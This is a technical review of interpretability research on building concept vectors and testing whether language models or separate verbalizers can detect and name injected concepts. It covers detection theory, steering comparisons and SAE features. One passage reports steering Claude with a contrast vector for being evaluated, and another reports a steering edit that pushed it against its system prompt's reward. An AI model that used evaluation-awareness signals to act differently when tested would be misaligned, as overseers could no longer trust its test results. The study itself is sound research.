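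The scoring method made little difference for Gemma, with naming rates of 31.3% for exact words, 33.3% for a language model judge and 34.7% for embeddings. But these were one-word answers about picturable objects, which allow fewer near misses than longer answers about abstract concepts. For example, Opus 4.1's description of "secrecy" as concealment or privacy would fail an exact match, though it describes the concept well.

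A grader's strictness can also depend on the alternatives it is given. In one of Lindsey's experiments, the grader saw ten words and picked the one most related to the model's answer. "Food" would count as correct for "bread" if the other nine were words like "lightning" and "denim", but perhaps not if one of them was "vegetables". *Towards interpreting any residual stream direction by scaling activation inversion* makes the choice harder by using alternatives from the same genre, whose vectors point in similar directions (median cosine similarity 0.73). A reader that recovers only the general topic could fail with these alternatives even if it did well on Lindsey's list.

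## How the same reader responds to differently built vectors

An experimenter can test how much a result depends on the way a vector is built by keeping the concept and the reader fixed and changing only the vector. Fonseca Rivera and Africa did this for detection. Less direct evidence comes from verbalizers that read kinds of vectors they weren't trained on, and from experiments that compare how well differently built vectors steer a model's output.

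### Nine methods and a random direction

Fonseca Rivera and Africa used the Gemma 2 9B model that they had trained to report word-prompt vectors, which they call CAA vectors. They built eight further vectors for each concept and added a random direction as a control. They gave all the vectors the same length, so only the directions differed. The eight methods belong to three families:

- Mean-based methods subtract one centre from another, as a word-prompt vector does. One method uses the geometric median, the point with the smallest total distance to the recordings. Another sorts the recordings into two clusters with the k-means algorithm and subtracts one cluster's centre from the other's.
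- Probe methods use the weights of a linear classifier trained to separate recordings for the concept from baseline recordings.
- Variance-based methods use the spread of the recordings. PCA is the principal component analysis described earlier. ICA, independent component analysis, picks a direction along which a few recordings have extreme values. LDA, linear discriminant analysis, picks the direction that best separates concept from baseline, relative to the spread within each.

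| Method | Family | Detection rate | Cosine similarity to the word-prompt vector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word-prompt vector | mean | 89% | 1.00 |
| Geometric median | mean | 96% | 0.94 |
| K-means | mean | 96% | 0.91 |
| Logistic regression | probe | 91% | 0.86 |
| Support vector machine | probe | 89% | 0.80 |
| Ridge regression | probe | 64% | 0.70 |
| PCA | variance | 1% | 0.29 |
| ICA | variance | 3% | 0.29 |
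| LDA | variance | 9% | 0.24 |
| Random direction | control | 0% | 0.00 |

Across the ten rows, detection and similarity to the word-prompt vector have a correlation above 0.9, but most of that comes from the gap between two clusters. No method has a similarity between 0.29 and 0.70, so it is unclear whether detection falls gradually or suddenly in that range. The pattern does not hold among the most similar vectors, where the model detected the two other mean-based kinds slightly more often than the word-prompt kind it was trained on. Those two may contain less noise because they use several recordings per concept, while the word-prompt vector uses a single prompt.

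The PCA result fits the failure described earlier, in which the calculation removes the mean difference and keeps the variation between prompts. The 17 prompts for each concept varied widely, from "Define {concept}." to a request for a short story.

The low rates at the bottom of the table may be specific to this model. In an eighth of the detection training examples, Fonseca Rivera and Africa injected a random vector and trained the model to deny that anything had been injected. The model may respond to a PCA vector about 73 degrees from the kind it was trained to report much as it does to those random vectors. A model trained without those examples might report the PCA vector.

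All nine methods also start from prompts that name the concept, so the comparison covers different calculations on similar recordings and includes no vectors built from contrasting texts or SAE features.

### When is an injection detectable?

Fonseca Rivera and Africa explain their results with a formula from signal detection:

SNR = α√(vᵀΣ⁻¹v)

SNR is the signal-to-noise ratio, and Σ is the covariance matrix of the activations, which describes how much they vary from prompt to prompt in each direction. The inverse, Σ⁻¹, gives little weight to directions in which activations vary a lot, so an injection is easy to detect if it moves the activation in a direction along which it normally varies little.

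The formula comes from the best possible detector of a known vector v, assuming that the natural variation is Gaussian. If H′ is the activation and μ its normal average for this prompt, the detector computes

s = vᵀΣ⁻¹(H′ − μ)

With δ = vᵀΣ⁻¹v, s has mean 0 and standard deviation √δ when there is no injection. An injection moves the mean to αδ but doesn't change the standard deviation, so the two means are αδ/√δ = α√δ standard deviations apart.

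For example, suppose the residual stream has two independent coordinates, with standard deviations of 10 and 1. The vectors (2, 0) and (0, 2) have equal lengths, but √δ is 0.2 for the first and 2 for the second. If the detector may raise a false alarm in 1% of trials, its detection rates are:

| Strength α | Vector (2, 0) | Vector (0, 2) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.3% | 9% |
| 1 | 1.7% | 37% |
| 2 | 2.7% | 95% |
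| 4 | 6% | almost 100% |

The second column rises steeply once the signal passes the threshold. The trained Gemma behaved similarly, detecting 0% of word-prompt vectors at strength 0.5, 56% at strength 1 and 94% at strength 2. This supports the formula only modestly, because many detectors with a threshold would produce a similar curve.

A trained model isn't given the injected vector in advance. Suppose it has learned to detect v, and the experimenter injects a different vector u of the same length. If activations vary equally in all directions, the SNR is multiplied by the cosine similarity between u and v. With an original SNR of 4 and a 1% false alarm rate, a similarity of 0.70 gives a detection rate of 68%, and a similarity of 0.29 gives 12%. These rates are close to those in the table of methods, but the SNR of 4 is arbitrary, so the match is only an illustration.

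The LDA result is harder to reconcile with the formula. For injections of a fixed length, the ideal detector responds most strongly to one along Σ⁻¹v, the direction that LDA estimates, but Gemma detected only 9% of the LDA vectors. One possible reason is that there were too few recordings to estimate Σ well in thousands of dimensions, which would leave the LDA vectors mostly noise. Another is that Gemma learned a cruder rule than the ideal detector's.

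For 18 concepts left out of training, Fonseca Rivera and Africa tracked the change each injection caused in the model's residual stream. Its cosine similarity to one shared "detection direction" rose steadily from about 0.2 at the injection layer to about 0.75 at the last. They then added a predicted version of the final change directly at the last layer, skipping the layers in between. The probability of a report was 0.503, almost the same as with a normal injection (0.502). Adding the original concept vector at the last layer gave only 0.326. This confirms that detection depends on the later layers' transformation, which training had fitted to word-prompt vectors.

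None of these figures measure naming. Fonseca Rivera and Africa report naming rates only for word-prompt vectors, and naming need not follow the same pattern as detection. In their theory, an ideal reader compares the injected vector with a template for every concept and picks the best match. A PCA vector for "bread" with a similarity of 0.29 to the bread template would still match it best if its similarity to all the other templates were near zero. The reader could then name the concept even though it would usually fail to detect the vector. When two concepts are close, such as "honor" and "dignity", a small change in the vector's direction could change the name without preventing detection.

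### Giving a vector to a separate verbalizer

A verbalizer has its own training data, which usually consists of whole activations from ordinary text. *Activation Oracles* describes a typical design. The prompt to the verbalizer gives the number of the layer that the vectors come from, then a row of question marks as placeholder tokens, then a question such as "Is this a positive sentiment?" After the verbalizer's second layer, the researchers add one vector v at each placeholder:

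h′ = h + ‖h‖ · v/‖v‖

Here h is the residual stream at the placeholder and ‖h‖ is its length. Every added vector therefore has the same length as the activation it is added to. The verbalizer can take vectors from different sources without a separate strength setting for each, but it receives no information about their original lengths.

The researchers trained the verbalizer on about a million examples. In 600,000 of them, the task was to predict the text before or after the point where an activation was recorded. The rest were questions about system prompts or yes-or-no questions about the text. Many examples used a single vector, so an input with only one vector resembles the verbalizer's training data.

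A lone concept vector is still an unusual input. Suppose that in a whole activation, (10, 2, 1), the first coordinate is shared by nearly all activations, the second represents bread and the third represents grammar. The corresponding concept vector is (0, 2, 0). If the residual stream at the placeholder has length 10, the formula turns these into:

| Input | Original vector | Vector added |
|---|---|---|
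| Whole activation | (10, 2, 1) | (9.8, 2.0, 1.0) |
| Concept vector | (0, 2, 0) | (0, 10, 0) |

Matching the lengths makes the bread coordinate five times as large as in the whole activation and leaves the shared coordinate at zero. That could make the concept easier to read, or it could put the input outside the range the verbalizer learned to handle. SAE encoders have a similar problem with contrast vectors.

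Difference vectors also contain negative amounts of whatever was more common on the subtracted side, and a verbalizer trained to describe what a text contains may be unable to express that. An SAE feature has no subtracted side, but it lacks the grammar and surrounding topic that come with a real token, so the question of what text came before a lone "bread" feature has no correct answer.

Verbalizers can partly interpret vectors built differently from those they trained on. *Activation Oracles* tested this with models fine-tuned on risky financial advice, bad medical advice or encouragement of dangerous sports. The researchers gave the original and the fine-tuned model the same harmless request for a joke and subtracted one set of activations from the other. They then asked the verbalizer, which had never trained on difference vectors, to describe what was happening in "this text". A GPT-5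 agent used the descriptions to guess what the fine-tuning had been about. Its guesses scored about 2 out of 5 on average, where a 2 meant identifying the topic. An existing method designed for such differences scored the same.

This is encouraging for contrast vectors, but it doesn't isolate how well the agent reads them. The agent could question both models before it answered, so some of its success may come from those conversations. The vectors also represent the difference between two models on one text, which may be easier or harder to read than the difference between two texts in one model.

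The researchers also tried adding SAE features to the training data. For Qwen3-8B, they kept about 45,000 features whose automatic explanations had passed a test, and wrote four yes-or-no questions about each. In a separate task, the verbalizer predicted the texts that activate a feature most. It became much better at describing features from these SAEs, but its scores on the main tests, which use whole activations or differences between models, hardly improved, and some fell slightly. Training on one kind of vector seems to help mainly with that kind, at least in this experiment. A reader such as SAEVerbalizer, which trained on SAE features alone, would therefore have an advantage on those features, and that advantage would be weak evidence about the other recipes.

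### Contrast vectors added to an ordinary message

Adding a concept vector to a real activation first can make it look more familiar. In the example above, adding three times the bread vector to (10, 0, 1) gives (10, 6, 1), which keeps the shared part and the grammar.

*Predictive Concept Decoders* reports a test of this kind with Llama 3.1 8B. The researchers took 58 concepts from Lindsey's study, including "recursion" and "betrayal" as well as ordinary nouns. For each concept, GPT-5 mini wrote two passages of about 5 to 15 words, one strongly hinting at the concept and the other using similar wording on a neutral topic. For "dog", the prompt suggested pairing a passage about someone with floppy ears who loves chasing toys with one about someone with two children who loves chasing her dreams. The concept vector was the difference between the activations for the two passages. Because the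 instructions asked for hints, many of the vectors may come from texts that never use the target word.

The researchers injected each vector at strength 3 while the model read the message "Hi." Three readers then had to report the concept:

- The Predictive Concept Decoder (PCD) reads activations through a bottleneck. An encoder scores each activation against 32,768 learned directions and passes on only the top 16. A decoder, which is a copy of Llama with a small trained addition, answers questions from those 16.
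- The LatentQA decoder has the same design and training data but no bottleneck, so it receives the whole activation.
- Llama itself answered the question "What concepts are you currently thinking about?" For this reader, the injection continued during the reply.

GPT-5 mini judged ten replies from each reader for each concept. The PCD named the concept directly much more often than either of the other readers, and it improved with more training.

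After the researchers removed the bottleneck from the trained PCD, it had exactly the same structure as the LatentQA decoder and received the same activations, but it named more of the concepts. Whether a concept can be read from a vector therefore depends on how the reader was trained, even among readers with the same architecture. Llama's poor self-reports are weaker evidence about the vectors, because an ordinary 8-billion-parameter model may be bad at naming the injected concept for any vector.

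The replies range from exact names to wrong guesses. For "Fibonacci", the PCD described the Fibonacci sequence and the golden ratio. For "satellites", it described space and astronomy, which the judge marked as related. For "dog", it described a virtual assistant, and for "countdown", it replied that it was thinking about "Hello", which was close to the actual message. With only one short pair per concept, these errors could come from a bad vector as easily as from a bad reader. Testing a second pair for the same concept would help show which was at fault.

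The search for matching features described earlier used these same vectors. For both the PCD's directions and the features of an SAE trained on the same text, the 16 closest matches reliably included at least one with a related description, but the SAE's descriptions matched the concept directly more often. A simple lookup can therefore recover much of the meaning of these contrast vectors without a language model reading them.

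### Verbalizers that learn by reconstruction

Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, trained a verbalizer differently. It writes a description of an activation, and a second model has to reconstruct the activation from the description alone. Both models are trained to improve the reconstruction. The activations come from the middle-to-late layers of Claude models and are used whole, scaled to length one.

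The experiment closest to an injection test used contrast vectors for the concept of being evaluated. Each vector was the difference between Claude Opus 4.6's activations on a prompt that told it it was being tested and its activations on a matched control prompt. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues injected the vectors at every layer while the model worked through six evaluations, and the verbalizer described the activations at 50 random tokens of each response. Adding the vectors made the descriptions mention evaluation more often on all six, and subtracting them made the descriptions mention it less often. This held even on tests such as MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions, where Claude's own text didn't mention being evaluated.

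The verbalizer here reads the activations of a steered model, which contain the contrast vector and other information. The result shows that the verbalizer's descriptions respond to the vector in the expected direction, but not that it could name the concept from the vector alone. One of the two prompts also mentions testing, so the vector may encode that word as well as the idea.

A lone vector would also remove one of the best checks on such a verbalizer, which often invents details. For a text about Korean historical records, for instance, it named a chronicle that the text didn't mention. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that claims about the general theme were more reliable than specific ones, and that claims repeated across neighbouring tokens were more likely to be true. A concept vector has no neighbouring tokens. An experimenter can sample several descriptions of it, but a consistent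 error would appear in all of them.

The second model also gives experimenters another way to build a vector. They edit a description, use the model to rebuild an activation from each version, and subtract one from the other. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues changed "rabbit" to "mouse" and other related words in the description of a half-finished rhyme. Steering with the difference made Claude finish with "mouse" or "house" in roughly half of the samples, though they note that this could be word leakage. In another test, Claude had to choose an odd number although its system prompt rewarded even ones. They changed "reward" to "penalty" in the description, and Claude then chose odd numbers much more often. The edit contained neither the numbers nor the word "odd", so the vector probably didn't promote the answer directly. Vectors like this one could be useful in injection tests because experimenters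 can predict their effect on the output, and that effect differs from their label.

### Readers taught by examples in the prompt

A model can also learn to identify injected concepts from examples in the conversation, with no change to its weights. Experimenters have tried this with five open-weight models, including Gemma 4 31B and Qwen3-32B. Each user message carried an injection, and each earlier reply contained the correct answer. The model had to answer for the last injection itself.

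With enough examples, Gemma and Qwen3-32B classified injections almost perfectly by layer (early, middle or late) and by strength (weak, medium or strong). Neither task required the model to identify the concept, but a harder one did. The model had to add two numbers and double the result if a particular emotion was injected, while ignoring other injected concepts. Gemma did well for anger, joy, sadness and love but much worse for fear and disgust.

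As with the numbered list of concepts, making the word "anger" more likely can't directly produce the right number. But the instructions name the emotion, so the model might still match a stored trace of the word with them.

The experimenters built all of these vectors by averaging activations over the model's own descriptions of a concept, subtracting the average for the other concepts, and scaling the result to length one. They could use the same setup to compare recipes by putting word-prompt vectors in the examples and a contrast vector or an SAE feature in the final message. A high score would then show that the model had learned something the two kinds of vector have in common.

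### Which recordings steer best

Researchers have compared ways of building concept vectors more systematically for steering a model's output than for getting the model to name the injected concept. The two measures overlap when the target is a word, since a model that mentions dogs in every reply counts as successfully steered towards "dog".

Ye, Ran and colleagues (2026), in *Where Steering Signals Come From*, kept the calculation and the injection method fixed and changed which text they recorded and at which token. They tested 20 targets in Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma 2 9B. Eleven were ordinary concepts such as "cat" and "coffee", and most of the others were styles, such as using many emoji. A reply counted as a success if it showed the target and was still readable. The scores average over up to five methods of calculation, at the best layers and strength found for each:

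| Recorded text | Position | Llama | Qwen | Gemma | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt only | last token | 34% | 51% | 59% | 48% |
| Prompt only | average of all tokens | 16% | 40% | 44% | 33% |
| Prompt and answer | last token | 6% | 21% | 47% | 25% |
| Prompt and answer | average of all tokens | 23% | 53% | 52% | 43% |
| Answer only | last token | 8% | 24% | 33% | 22% |
| Answer only | average of all tokens | 12% | 19% | 28% | 20% |

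On average, vectors built from activations on the answers alone were the weakest, even though the answers contain the target. Vectors built from the last token of the prompt, just before the model begins its answer, were the strongest. In Qwen, however, averaging over the prompt and answer worked slightly better than using the last prompt token.

Ye and colleagues wrote prompts that stop just before the target word would appear. One prompt for "dog" asks for a sentence about dogs and ends with a reply that breaks off after "Mornings feel easier when I see my". The version that also included three finished examples gave the best vectors in all three models. The researchers conclude that steering depends more on what the model is about to do than on what the text already contains.

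These results support the earlier suspicion that word-prompt vectors recorded at the last token include the model's preparation to say the word. Recording at the last token makes vectors good at steering, but this preparation is also most likely there. An injection test that uses these vectors may therefore produce high naming scores only because they push the model to say the word.

The recording before "dog" reflects the unfinished sentence as well as the target, so Ye and colleagues subtract a recording of the same unfinished sentence without the instructions and examples about dogs. This leaves mostly the effect of having dogs as the target, and it improved steering compared with ordinary contrasts. For a naming test, it could make matters worse, because it keeps the preparation to say "dog" and removes much of the rest.

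### Mean differences against SAE features

AxBench, the steering benchmark that Arad and colleagues used to test their filter, is the best-known early comparison of these two methods. In its early 2025 results, mean differences steered Gemma 2 models better than SAE features did, and prompting the model worked better than either. Filtering the features later produced large gains, which showed that part of the gap came from the choice of features.

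In *A Comparative Analysis of Sparse Autoencoder and Activation Difference in Language Model Steering*, Xie (2025) compared the mean difference with SAE features on formatting instructions in the instruction-tuned Gemma 2 9B. For the mean difference, Xie subtracted activations for prompts without an instruction from those for the same prompts with it. To choose SAE features, Xie listed the most active features at the last token with and without the instruction, then kept those that appeared only with it.

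| Method | Replies in valid JSON | Replies in lower case |
|---|---|---|
| Mean difference | 97.6% | 95.6% |
| Best single SAE feature | 43.9% | 92.2% |
| Second feature | 25.6% | 91.1% |
| Third feature | 0% | none tested |

All three features for JSON, a format for structured data, had Neuronpedia labels related to JSON, but steering with one of them never produced a valid reply. The two lower-case features worked almost as well as the mean difference, although their labels were about subjects such as audio and punctuation. A reader graded against these labels would be marked right for answering "JSON" for the failed feature and wrong for answering "lower case" for either lower-case feature, even though that answer describes its effect. Steering success therefore can't be used to measure naming success.

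Every reply produced with the mean-difference vector for JSON began with "fastjson", the name of a software library. Xie then removed the vector and put "fastjson" at the end of the prompt, which worked less well than the vector. The vector evidently encoded both that specific next word and something more general about the format.

Xie reports that the ranking reversed on mathematical problems, where a feature related to reasoning did better than the mean difference when its strength decreased over the reply. At constant strength, the feature could make the model repeat a single word. The better recipe for steering therefore depends on the task, the chosen feature and how the experimenter applies the vector.

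### A direct comparison of names

None of these experiments tests one reader on vectors built in all three ways. An experimenter could do this by choosing 50 concepts and building three vectors for each at the same layer: a word-prompt vector, a contrast vector from texts that avoid the word, and an SAE feature whose label has passed checks against both the feature's input and its effect. The experimenter could then scale the 150 vectors to the same length and inject each into the same model, or add each to the same ordinary activation for a verbalizer to read.

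The reader's training matters as much as these settings. Using Fonseca Rivera and Africa's Gemma would give an advantage to word-prompt vectors, and using SAEVerbalizer would give one to features. A verbalizer trained only on whole activations, or on equal numbers of all three kinds, would be fairer, with the 50 test concepts left out of the training data.

Applying the logit lens to each vector would show how much of the result could come from the word itself. Suppose the reader names the concept more often from word-prompt vectors than from contrast vectors, but only when the logit lens ranks the concept's name near the top. Then the word-prompt recipe probably does better because its vectors encode the concept's name. Choosing only concepts with a well-labelled SAE feature would limit the test to concepts that an SAE represents cleanly, so the scores might not carry over to concepts such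 as betrayal that may be spread over many features.
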